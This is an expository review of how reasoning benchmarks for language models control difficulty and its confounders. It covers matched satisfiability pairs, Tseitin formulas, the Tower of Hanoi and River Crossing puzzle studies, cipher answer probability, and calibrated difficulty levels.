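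To remove the advantage of a default answer, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made a single edit that left it satisfiable, by negating one literal, replacing one literal with another variable or deleting one clause. The two formulas in a pair have the same variables and almost the same density. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right:

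$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i B_i$$

Here M is the number of pairs, Aᵢ is 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and 0 otherwise, and Bᵢ is defined the same way for the unsatisfiable one. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and an ADR of 0. A model that is right on every satisfiable formula and on 60% of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 80% and an ADR of 0.6.

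ADR needs its own baseline, which depends on how often a guesser answers "satisfiable". Tossing a coin for each formula gives an ADR of 0.25, while guessing "satisfiable" 80% of the time gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Zhang and colleagues report that models without extended reasoning typically scored below 0.2 on formulas with 25 or more variables. These scores are below the coin-toss score, so differences between them may reflect how strongly each model favored one answer more than any difference in ability.

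An ADR well below the accuracy is not by itself evidence of bias. On a set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 0.60, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that accuracy overstates its ability. But GPT-5 was right on about 76% of the satisfiable problems and 79% of the unsatisfiable ones. If its errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, the ADR would be 0.76 × 0.79, or 0.60.

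On the 3-SAT pairs, GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 at 25 variables to 0.35 at 50. Only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished before the time limit, and if those were the easier ones, the true ADR at that size would be lower. Label balance and density are unlikely to explain the decline, since the pairs control for both.

Zhang and colleagues also translated the same pairs of formulas into vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of nodes in a network so that every link touches a chosen node. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, although the correct answers were the same. Translation can make a problem longer as well as change its format. The textbook method uses two nodes per variable and three per clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network of 350 nodes.

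Choosing the density can also limit how well a default answer scores. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested models on sets of English sentences such as "Every carpenter admires some writer". It used only settings in which a random set had between a 35% and a 65% chance of being satisfiable, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right at most about 65% of the time. For sentences with verbs, finding these settings meant considering two densities together, the number of sentences per noun and the number per verb.

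### Different structures with the same number of clauses

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer et al., 2026) varies the structure of 2-SAT formulas while holding the number of clauses nearly fixed. It uses five generators, one of which only duplicates an existing formula to test whether models notice the repetition. A simple algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula quickly, so differences in accuracy between these formulas can't come from a large difference in how much search they require.

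One generator makes unsatisfiable formulas from a cycle of implications. It relies on the fact that "not-a or b" means the same as "a implies b". A small example uses four variables:

1. The generator builds a chain from a to its opposite: a implies b, and b implies not-a. The clauses are "not-a or b" and "not-b or not-a", so a cannot be true.
2. It builds a chain back to a: not-a implies c, c implies d, and d implies a. The clauses are "a or c", "not-c or d" and "not-d or a", so a cannot be false.
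3. It can add filler clauses on other variables, which are easy to satisfy and don't affect the contradiction.
4. It presents the clauses in the order of the chains or shuffles them.

Moving a variable from one chain to the other changes the problem's structure but keeps its five clauses and four variables. Es-sebbani and colleagues expected cycles with one long and one short chain to be the hardest, because the model must follow the long chain to the end. At 75 clauses, cycles with two chains of similar length were harder instead, but the effect was not consistent at other sizes.

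The other three main generators make satisfiable formulas. One requires each variable in a set to be equal or opposite to another variable. Another forces some variables to fixed values (a backbone) and adds clauses that all favour the same value for the rest. The last uses a single bridge clause to link a group of clauses that favour "true" with a group that favour "false". The table gives results at 50 clauses for three of the seven models. Each cell covers 10 formulas in six wordings and shows the share of correct decisions, followed by the share of cases with a valid assignment.

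| Structure | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication cycle (unsatisfiable) | 11.7% | 81.7% | 56.7% |
| Tied variables | 93.3%, 0.0% | 98.3%, 8.3% | 100%, 8.3% |
| Two groups with a bridge | 98.3%, 13.3% | 100%, 61.7% | 100%, 83.3% |
| Backbone | 98.3%, 71.7% | 100%, 76.7% | 100%, 98.3% |

The cycles are also the only unsatisfiable formulas tested, so the low scores on them do not show that the cycle structure is hard. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labeled 88.3% of them satisfiable. It got none of the smallest cycles (five clauses) right but 20% of the largest (100 clauses).

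The valid assignments are better evidence, since the three families in that comparison are all satisfiable and have the same number of clauses. GPT-OSS-120B found a valid assignment for 98.3% of the backbone formulas and 8.3% of those with tied variables. It correctly judged all of these formulas satisfiable, so a benchmark that scored only decisions would not have shown the 90-point gap.

Part of this gap may be due to the satisfiability ratio. Each tie uses two clauses and halves the share of assignments that work, so with 50 clauses only one assignment in 2²⁵, or about 34 million, satisfies the formula. But the ratio does not explain the whole gap, because formulas with 20 clauses all have 10 ties and a ratio of 1 in 1,024, and accuracy on them still fell markedly as the proportion of free variables rose. This effect was statistically significant at 20 clauses (p < 0.005) but not when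 Es-sebbani and colleagues combined all sizes (p = 0.31). It could be due to the total number of variables, which also rises with the number of free variables.

Presentation also affected accuracy. Shuffling the clauses changed it significantly for every generator, and improved it for tied variables. Accuracy was about 25 points lower when another language model rewrote the clauses as short narratives than when they were put into fixed sentence templates. *SATQuest* (2025) similarly reports that models have particular trouble outside familiar mathematical formats.

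### Resolution proofs and Tseitin formulas

None of these experiments varied solver hardness on its own. Hardness changes along with density in random 3-SAT and is always low in 2-SAT. Researchers can separate hardness from density by using formulas whose shortest proofs of unsatisfiability differ greatly in length.

Resolution is a proof method with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not-x", where A and B stand for any further literals. Deriving the empty clause proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. In the four-clause formula that illustrated DPLL, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not-x₂" give "x₁", the other two clauses give "not-x₁", and these together give the empty clause, so the proof takes three steps. Modern solvers extend DPLL with clause learning, which uses resolution to derive a new clause from each failed assignment, or conflict. Such a solver cannot quickly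 prove a formula unsatisfiable if all of the formula's resolution proofs are very long.

Tseitin formulas, named after the logician Grigori Tseitin, allow this kind of control. They start from a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges. Each edge is a variable, and each vertex has a rule that either an odd or an even number of its edges must be true. Adding up the true edges at every vertex counts each one twice, so the total is always even. If an odd number of vertices need an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A vertex with three edges needs four clauses, one for each combination of edge values that breaks its rule.

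The shape of the graph determines the length of the proof. Adding the requirements of several vertices cancels the edges between them and leaves a parity requirement on the edges that lead out of the group. On a ladder, a proof can add vertices from one end to the other, and the intermediate statements stay short because only a few edges lead out of the group at any point. On an expander, a graph in which every large group of vertices has many edges leading out, the statements become long. A parity requirement on w variables takes 2ʷ⁻¹ clauses, and resolution proofs for formulas on expanders grow exponentially.

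This difficulty is specific to resolution, since a method that adds parities directly can refute both kinds of formula quickly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) nonetheless argues that Tseitin formulas are hard for language models too, because the individual clauses don't reveal the parity rule behind them.

*Beyond Clause Count*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jiang and Cai, proposes proof complexity as a way to diagnose failures on unsatisfiable formulas. In a preliminary study, they found that Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses but from different graph families could differ substantially in difficulty for language models. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong preference for one answer.

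### A test with density nearly fixed

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tests whether proof hardness predicts which formulas models get wrong. It mainly compares Tseitin formulas on expanders with those on ladders with the same number of vertices. The expander formulas have a density of 2.67. The ladder formulas given to the models have 10, 16 or 22 variables, with densities of 2.40, 2.50 and 2.55 respectively. No clause in either family has more than three literals.

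Verma first confirmed the difference with Glucose, a clause-learning solver. At about 60 variables, the expander formulas caused 51 times as many conflicts on average as the other family, with a median of 5,550 compared with 117. The expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers. Random unsatisfiable formulas with a density of 6 were easier still, with a median of 43.5 conflicts.

Three models then judged 60 formulas from each of these families, plus 60 satisfiable random formulas and three pigeonhole formulas. A pigeonhole formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. This is impossible, but the shortest resolution proof that it is impossible grows exponentially with n. The table shows the share of correct answers, with missing answers counted as wrong.

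| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Tseitin, expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin, ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander, in points | +20 | −32 | +17 |

If proof hardness predicted accuracy, every model should have done better on the ladder formulas. Llama 3.3 did (p = 0.015) and Mistral may have (p = 0.060), but Llama 4 did much worse (p < 0.001). The pooled gap is only 1.7 points (p = 0.74), but it averages opposite effects, so it does not show that structure is irrelevant. Across all unsatisfiable formulas, correct answers were slightly more common when Glucose had more conflicts (r = +0.15). Density was no better a predictor, since the densest unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable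 family for Glucose but among the hardest for two of the models.

Verma's test has important limits. The factor of 51 applies at about 60 variables, but Verma tested the models on formulas with about 12 to 24, where expanders caused only 3.3 to 3.6 times as many conflicts as ladders. On larger formulas, the models' accuracy would have been too low to compare. The graphs also differ visibly, because the four corners of a ladder have two edges each, which produces eight two-literal clauses that the expander formulas lack.

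The models answered only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", without giving a proof or an assignment. Every Tseitin formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model's score on them is how often it answered "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 scored 100% on satisfiable random formulas and 0% on unsatisfiable ones, as it would if it called every random formula satisfiable. The gap between its scores on ladders and expanders could also come from a default answer that depends on how a formula looks. Matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable Tseitin formulas could test this, because reversing the requirement at one vertex makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable without changing the graph, the density or the clause lengths.

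Asking models for proofs would distinguish reasoning from lucky guesses, but it introduces another source of error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* required models to write proofs that a program could check. Some leading models made more syntax errors than logical errors. For example, they inserted ordinary sentences without marking them as comments.

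Verma is the paper's only author, and none of the three models is at the frontier. Verma left a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, out of the main results because it gave no usable verdict on 78% of the formulas. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, which is stronger but also no longer current, so the accuracy levels in all these experiments may be out of date.

Verma and, earlier, Jiang and Cai found large differences between Tseitin families with similar numbers of clauses, which counts against grading by clause count. They disagree about whether proof length explains those differences. Verma argues that Jiang and Cai's results can't isolate proof length because their formulas also differed in number of variables, input length and clause length. Verma's own comparison controls for these more closely and shows that the direction of the gap depends on the model. Because the formulas are so small,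 however, the comparison can't rule out that much larger differences in proof length would have an effect.

Es-sebbani and colleagues show that models can fail on formulas that are trivial for a solver, but their work does not bear on that dispute because all 2-SAT formulas have short proofs. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 kept a high ADR on 2-SAT pairs up to 50 variables, while its ADR on 3-SAT pairs fell to 0.35. This seems to favour solver hardness, but the 2-SAT prompts could be much shorter for the same number of variables, because 2-SAT clauses are shorter and random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable with far fewer clauses.

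### The same formula with different labels

Verma also changed the appearance of formulas without changing their logic. For each of five pigeonhole formulas, with 3 to 7 holes, Verma made 15 versions by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. These changes do not affect the length of the shortest resolution proof.

Llama 3.3 answered correctly for all five formulas in their standard form but for only 6.7% of the altered versions. Llama 4 answered correctly for none of the standard forms and 6.7% of the altered versions. Llama 3.3 may have memorised that the standard form, a famous example in logic, is unsatisfiable. If so, its perfect score on pigeonhole formulas in the main experiment would reflect memorisation.

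Verma tested this idea with satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 misclassified 18.8% of them as unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The 16.7-point difference is consistent with recognition but falls below Verma's preset threshold of 25 points. For Llama 4, the difference was only 2.1 points. Verma therefore concludes that surface form matters for some models but does not claim that recognition is the general cause. The relabelling result rests on only five underlying formulas.

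Shuffling a formula changed how much work Gent and Walsh's simple DPLL solver did, but relabelling one changed the answer Llama 3.3 gave. If a benchmark presents each formula in only one form, researchers could therefore attribute a result to the formula's logic when it was caused by the notation.

### Tokens as a measure of cost

A model might answer hard formulas poorly and still work longer on them. The number of tokens it generates roughly measures that effort, much like a solver's count of conflicts.

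Verma found no consistent link between the type of formula and the number of tokens a model generated. Llama 3.3 generated a median of 555 tokens on expander formulas and 557 on ladder formulas. Llama 4 generated fewer on expanders (1,222.5) than on ladders (1,387). Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, also generated fewer on expanders when limited to 16,384 tokens, with medians of 8,385 and 9,998. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it generated more on expanders, with medians of 19,976 and 17,889, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

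Input length is a likely confounder here. Among the expander formulas at the lower limit, Nemotron's token count rose with the number of conflicts (rank correlation 0.33), but the correlation fell to −0.01 once Verma controlled for the number of clauses. Larger formulas have more clauses and cause more conflicts, so a model that wrote more only because the inputs were longer would appear to respond to solver hardness.

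The random unsatisfiable formulas separate length from solver hardness more clearly. With the same number of variables, they have 2.25 times as many clauses as the expander formulas but cause fewer solver conflicts. Nemotron reached the lower token limit on all 28 random unsatisfiable formulas for which it gave a verdict, and its accuracy on that family was 3.6%. Verma could not calculate a correlation for these formulas because the number of tokens Nemotron would have used without the limit is unknown.

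Hazra and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DeepSeek R1. The number of tokens it generated rose with density and remained high past the transition, where a solver's running time falls. They attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before concluding that a formula has no solution. But when the number of variables is fixed, a denser formula is also a longer input, so input length could also explain their results.

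Efficiency depends on how much accuracy additional tokens would bring, so high token use on formulas that are easy for solvers does not prove that a model wastes effort. Verma notes that measuring this gain in accuracy would require running each formula at several levels of effort.

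## Puzzles and ciphers generated to a chosen size

A program can generate a puzzle of almost any size by adding disks to a tower or blocks to a stack, and a simulator can check every move of a solution. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four such puzzles to test reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that carries over to harder problems.

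The rules of the puzzles are as follows:

- In Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves them to another peg one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red checkers face n blue ones in a row, with one empty space between them. The colours swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
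- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues varied the number of disks, checkers, pairs or blocks in each puzzle. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but both kinds failed on the largest puzzles. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models used more tokens until accuracy was close to collapse, then used fewer, although they were mostly well below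 the 64,000-token limit.

Each size had only one starting position and one goal, so all 25 attempts at each size were at the same problem. Everything else that depends on size, such as the length of the solution and how often similar puzzles appear in training data, therefore changed with it. Standardisation can't separate these effects, because the puzzles didn't vary within a size.

### Number of moves and amount of search

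Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but no search if the solver knows the method. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes one more than twice the number of moves for n − 1 disks, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. Another rule gives each move without planning. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

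River Crossing with three pairs and a two-person boat takes only 11 moves, but the solver has to choose the passengers for every crossing. Many choices break the rule about agents, and others only undo earlier progress. The search is still small for a computer. The six people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 positions, compared with 3⁸ = 6,561 for eight disks on three pegs.

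Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed as early as move 4 of the three-pair crossing. Three reasoning models had more than 50% accuracy on towers that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed on River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that needed about 10. The number of moves therefore predicts accuracy within one puzzle but not between puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues accept this, and say they use size mainly to track how a model performs within each puzzle. They suggest that the models saw few large River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, familiarity would be a confounder, but they did not measure it.

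Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Choosing each move in Tower of Hanoi takes a small, fixed amount of work, whereas finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard. Lawsen adds that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt would have attempted a harder problem than the one the simulator scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer includes "minimum".

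### Output limits and accumulated errors

Lawsen's comment is a short preprint dated 10 June 2025, and a language model wrote most of it. Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the most serious error in the original study. Lawsen writes in a footnote that Anthropic's Claude Opus deserved to be first author, but that the preprint server's policies did not allow it. The experiments used too few trials for a strong statistical test, and Lawsen has since corrected one of the main calculations.

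That calculation concerned the claim that models fail on Tower of Hanoi because they run out of tokens. The first version assumed that a model writes out the full list of moves at every step of its reasoning, so a model with a 64,000-token limit would run out at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models write the list only once for large towers. At about 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution then takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit matters only above 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have removed the towers with more than 12 disks, but the collapse began at seven or eight.

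Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But a model that only cut its answer short would leave a correct but incomplete list, and most of the failures contain a wrong move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023.

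Small errors could also accumulate. Lawsen gives the chance of getting every token right as pᵀ, where p is the chance of getting each token right and T is the number of tokens, but objects that this formula ignores a model's ability to adapt. The table uses the same formula for moves instead of tokens, with an assumed 99% chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance that every move is right |
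|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |

Accuracy falls from 73% to 8% between five and eight disks, even though the error rate per move stays the same, because three extra disks multiply the number of moves by about eight. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would therefore show a collapse without any loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek R1's results are consistent with this. It solved the eight-disk tower in 18.2% of attempts, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve the nine-disk tower about 3% of the time, and its accuracy did collapse at nine disks.

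A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were the same on every move, the first error would tend to come at about the same point in both. Shojaee and colleagues also reran R1 without random sampling, so that it always chose the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse. But a model can make mistakes without sampling, so this test does not rule out accumulated errors.

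Two further tests were meant to separate knowing the method from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes as before. For Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the difficulty lies in carrying out the method. But the Checker Jumping algorithm involves trying moves and backtracking when they fail, so the model still has to search. Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy. This shows that the models know the method, but the same few lines of code work for any number of disks, so the number of disks no longer affects how hard the task is.

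*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model made 10 attempts at each size from three to ten disks. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle. Errors could still accumulate, because the model had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right.

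When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks. In most of these attempts, they made only legal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without reaching the goal. Those attempts failed because the models didn't keep to a plan, not because of occasional slips.

### Boat capacity in River Crossing

River Crossing has a second parameter, the boat's capacity, k. A puzzle with N pairs has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a two-person boat can take at most three pairs across and a three-person boat at most five. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups. Lawsen pointed out that all their puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and that these were scored as failures by the model.

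Shojaee and colleagues left these puzzles out of the revised paper, explaining that a boat for four would change the puzzle too much. They also noted that most models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. Lawsen's objection therefore invalidates the results for six or more pairs but does not explain the collapse.

Boat capacity is a confounder even among the solvable puzzles, because it rises from two to three when the number of pairs rises from three to four. Three pairs with a boat for two need 11 crossings, but four pairs with a boat for three can manage in nine. If a, b, c and d are the actors and A, B, C and D their agents, one solution is:

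1. a, b and c cross, and c returns.
2. c and d cross, and d returns.
3. A, B and C cross, and C and c return.
4. C and D cross, and a returns.
5. a, c and d cross.

Five pairs can cross in 11 moves, so the solution is no longer for five pairs than for three. A curve of accuracy against the number of pairs mixes the effect of more people with that of a bigger boat.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and varied the boat's capacity from two to four people and the number of pairs up to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, especially with five pairs. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That solution takes 197 crossings, 99 over and 98 back, but requires no search. One pair stays in the boat and takes the others across one pair at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent.

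Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the peak at five pairs to the phase transition in satisfiability. They suggest that larger groups in a boat for three are easier because they have more solutions, but under their own solvability rule those groups have no solution. The larger puzzles that the model solved easily had a boat for four, so the extra seat is a simpler explanation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with a boat for two, the setting in which the earlier models failed at three pairs, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models. The evidence comes from one model with 10 attempts per setting, and even 10 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. Neither study tested any of today's leading models.

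### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding shifts every letter back by the same number, whatever the message says. Yet *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy at reversing lists of words was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

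McCoy and colleagues had predicted this effect from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in internet text. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. In one example, they encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13 and again with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, and GPT-4 decoded that version correctly. For the other version, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

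The probability of the answer is therefore a parameter of the input distribution, and counting letters doesn't measure it. If a benchmark took its long messages from ordinary prose and made its short ones from random words, a model like GPT-4 could do better on the long messages, which would make longer ciphers look easier.

The effect persisted in OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. This 45-point gap was larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, even though o1-preview was the better model. o1-preview also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely answers.

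At first, o1-preview solved nearly all the items in both the common and rare versions of tasks, but a gap appeared when McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter "i", the model sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. Even on the easy task of making acronyms, where it had 100% accuracy with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, it used far more tokens for the second letters. Accuracy close to 100% can hide a difference in how much work the items take.

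### Changing one property at a time

*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) uses a factorial design like the one Hooker recommended to test models on counting problems. In one example, the model must count the ways to choose five of seven books and arrange them on a shelf. The five must include both mathematics books and the physics book, with the mathematics books next to each other and to the left of the physics book.

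There are 6 ways to choose the other two books from the remaining four. If the mathematics books count as one block, there are 24 ways to order the block and the other three books, and the block is to the left of the physics book in half of them. The two books in the block can go in either order, so the answer is 6 × 12 × 2 = 144. One of GPT-5.5's recurring errors was to leave out the factor for the order inside such a block, which would give 72 here.

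In their main controlled test, Zhou and colleagues used five set sizes from 6 to 14 objects, zero to three constraints and four types of operation, with 25 problems for each of the 80 combinations. For most models, accuracy fell as the number of objects or constraints rose. Among the operations, models did worst on arrangements with rules about relative order and better on simple selections. Every size had the same mix of operations, so the mix did not confound the effect of size.

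Other properties could still have contributed. Zhou and colleagues discarded any problem that their exact solver could not finish in 2,000 seconds. The solver takes longer with more objects and constraints, so the remaining large problems may be easier than typical problems of that size. Zhou and colleagues also limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. Verma's tests on small logical formulas showed that reasoning models can need more than that, so the objection about output limits is more serious here than for an eight-disk tower.

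A separate test varied how many operations the model had to apply in sequence, from one to four, with ten objects and no constraints. Accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. But more operations also require a longer problem statement, so the drop could come from the extra reasoning steps, the extra text, or both.

### Difficulty levels based on a reference model

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, defined difficulty by a model's accuracy instead of puzzle size. NOLLI contains 7,500 generated puzzles of 15 types, some in English and some in Korean. Choi and colleagues adjusted each generator's settings and retested their reference model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 puzzles per level until it solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. For eight types, they calibrated only the English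 puzzles and used the same settings in Korean. Of the 75 combinations of task and level, 72 fell within the intended range.

The most obvious measure of size rises from Easy to Hard in eight of the 15 types. In the other seven, it stays fixed, changes irregularly or falls. Every Sudoku grid is 9 × 9, for example, but the number of cells filled in at the start drops from 41 to 33. The measure falls in two types, Kinship and the English version of Cipher. In Kinship, the model reads a conversation about a family photo and gives the Korean term for one of the relatives. In the English Cipher, it decodes text in which a repeating keyword determines the shift for each letter, and the Hard level also reorders the letters.

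| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship: steps in the chain of relations | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Kinship: irrelevant remarks in the conversation | 15 | 112 |
| Kinship: accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 31% |
| English Cipher: letters in the answer | 20–24 | 6–10 |
| English Cipher: layers of encryption | 1 | 2 |
| English Cipher: accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 23% |

Cipher's difficulty increased by more than the drop in accuracy shows, because the hard ciphers also use shorter texts. If errors on different letters were independent, a model that solved 75% of 22-letter ciphers would solve about 90% of eight-letter ones. The model solved only 23% of the hard ciphers, so the extra layer and other changes lowered accuracy far more than the shorter text raised it.

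These cases show that a harder puzzle need not be larger. They don't show that size fails as a measure of difficulty in about half of all benchmarks, because Choi and colleagues chose which settings to change and could have made Sudoku harder by using a larger grid. The result also depends on how size is defined. Hard Kinship puzzles have shorter chains of relations than easy ones but much longer conversations, so they are larger if size is measured in words.

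Choi and colleagues adjusted the settings until Gemini 3 Flash, the reference model, did worse on the harder puzzles, so citing its results as evidence for the difficulty levels would be circular. Whether the levels apply more widely depends on how other models perform. Of the 15 other models, 12 scored above 3% overall, and each of those 12 attempted 25 tasks, counting the English and Korean versions separately. In 255 of the resulting 300 cases (85%), accuracy fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard. A random order would produce this pattern in about one case in six, or 50 of the 300. The order therefore clearly carries over to other models, although the 300 cases are not independent and one of the models, Gemini 3.1, comes from the same family as the reference model.

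The exceptions can still change a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59% of the easy Kinship puzzles, 54% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.5 fell from 68% on the easy puzzles to 33% on the hard ones. GPT-5.5 was 9 points ahead on the easy puzzles and 44 points behind on the hard ones. Because the gap between the models varies with difficulty (effect modification), their overall ranking on Kinship depends on the mix of levels.

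Choi and colleagues also recalibrated four tasks using two other reference models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The order of the levels held for all three models in seven of the eight resulting sets, but the accuracy at each level carried over less well. On English ciphers calibrated to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that model solved 82% at the easy level, 55% at medium and 21% at hard, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 73%, 11% and 6%. A medium level calibrated to one model can therefore be almost as hard for another model as the hard level.

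In another check, Choi and colleagues generated 50 new puzzles per level for eight tasks. The order of the levels held in all eight, and 20 of the 24 accuracy figures stayed within the intended range. This is good evidence that the levels do not depend on a lucky choice of puzzles. But the check does not address the circularity, because the team again tested Gemini 3 Flash.

More recently, GPT-5.5 solved 95.3% of NOLLI's English ciphers, even though the easy ones decode to random letters, so a recent model can solve some ciphers with unlikely answers. NOLLI has no matching English ciphers with likely answers, so it does not show whether the effect McCoy and colleagues found has disappeared.

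Calibration can also hide differences in why puzzles are hard. The English and Korean ciphers are about equally hard for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 51.0% and 54.7% of them, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of the English ciphers and only 5.7% of the Korean ones. The language of the prompt is unlikely to be the reason, because on the eight puzzle types that differed only in language, the gap between English and Korean was at most 5 points for each of the 12 models.

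Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, and the cipher requires a model to take the blocks apart, shift the letters and put them back together. Choi and colleagues tested these steps separately on 150 puzzles from a related task. The 12 models averaged 97.9% when they only had to shift letters that were already separated. Their average dropped to 26.7% when they had to take the blocks apart first, and to 28.2% when they had to reassemble them afterwards.

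## Long texts with the same question

Long-context benchmarks test how well language models use long inputs, usually by varying the number of tokens. A common design keeps the question and the passage that answers it the same and adds other text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), for example, puts 128-token chunks from other items in front of that passage until the input reaches 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The paper describes this design as isolating the effect of length.

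But the added text changes more than the length. If the answering passage has 128 tokens, its share of the input falls from 50% to about 6%. It also starts halfway through the shortest input but close to the end of the longest. The chunks come from the same dataset, so a longer input contains more passages that resemble an answer. A longer input is also more likely to contain another chunk that shares a distinctive word with the question, which makes that word less useful for finding the answer. Any of these changes could lower accuracy.

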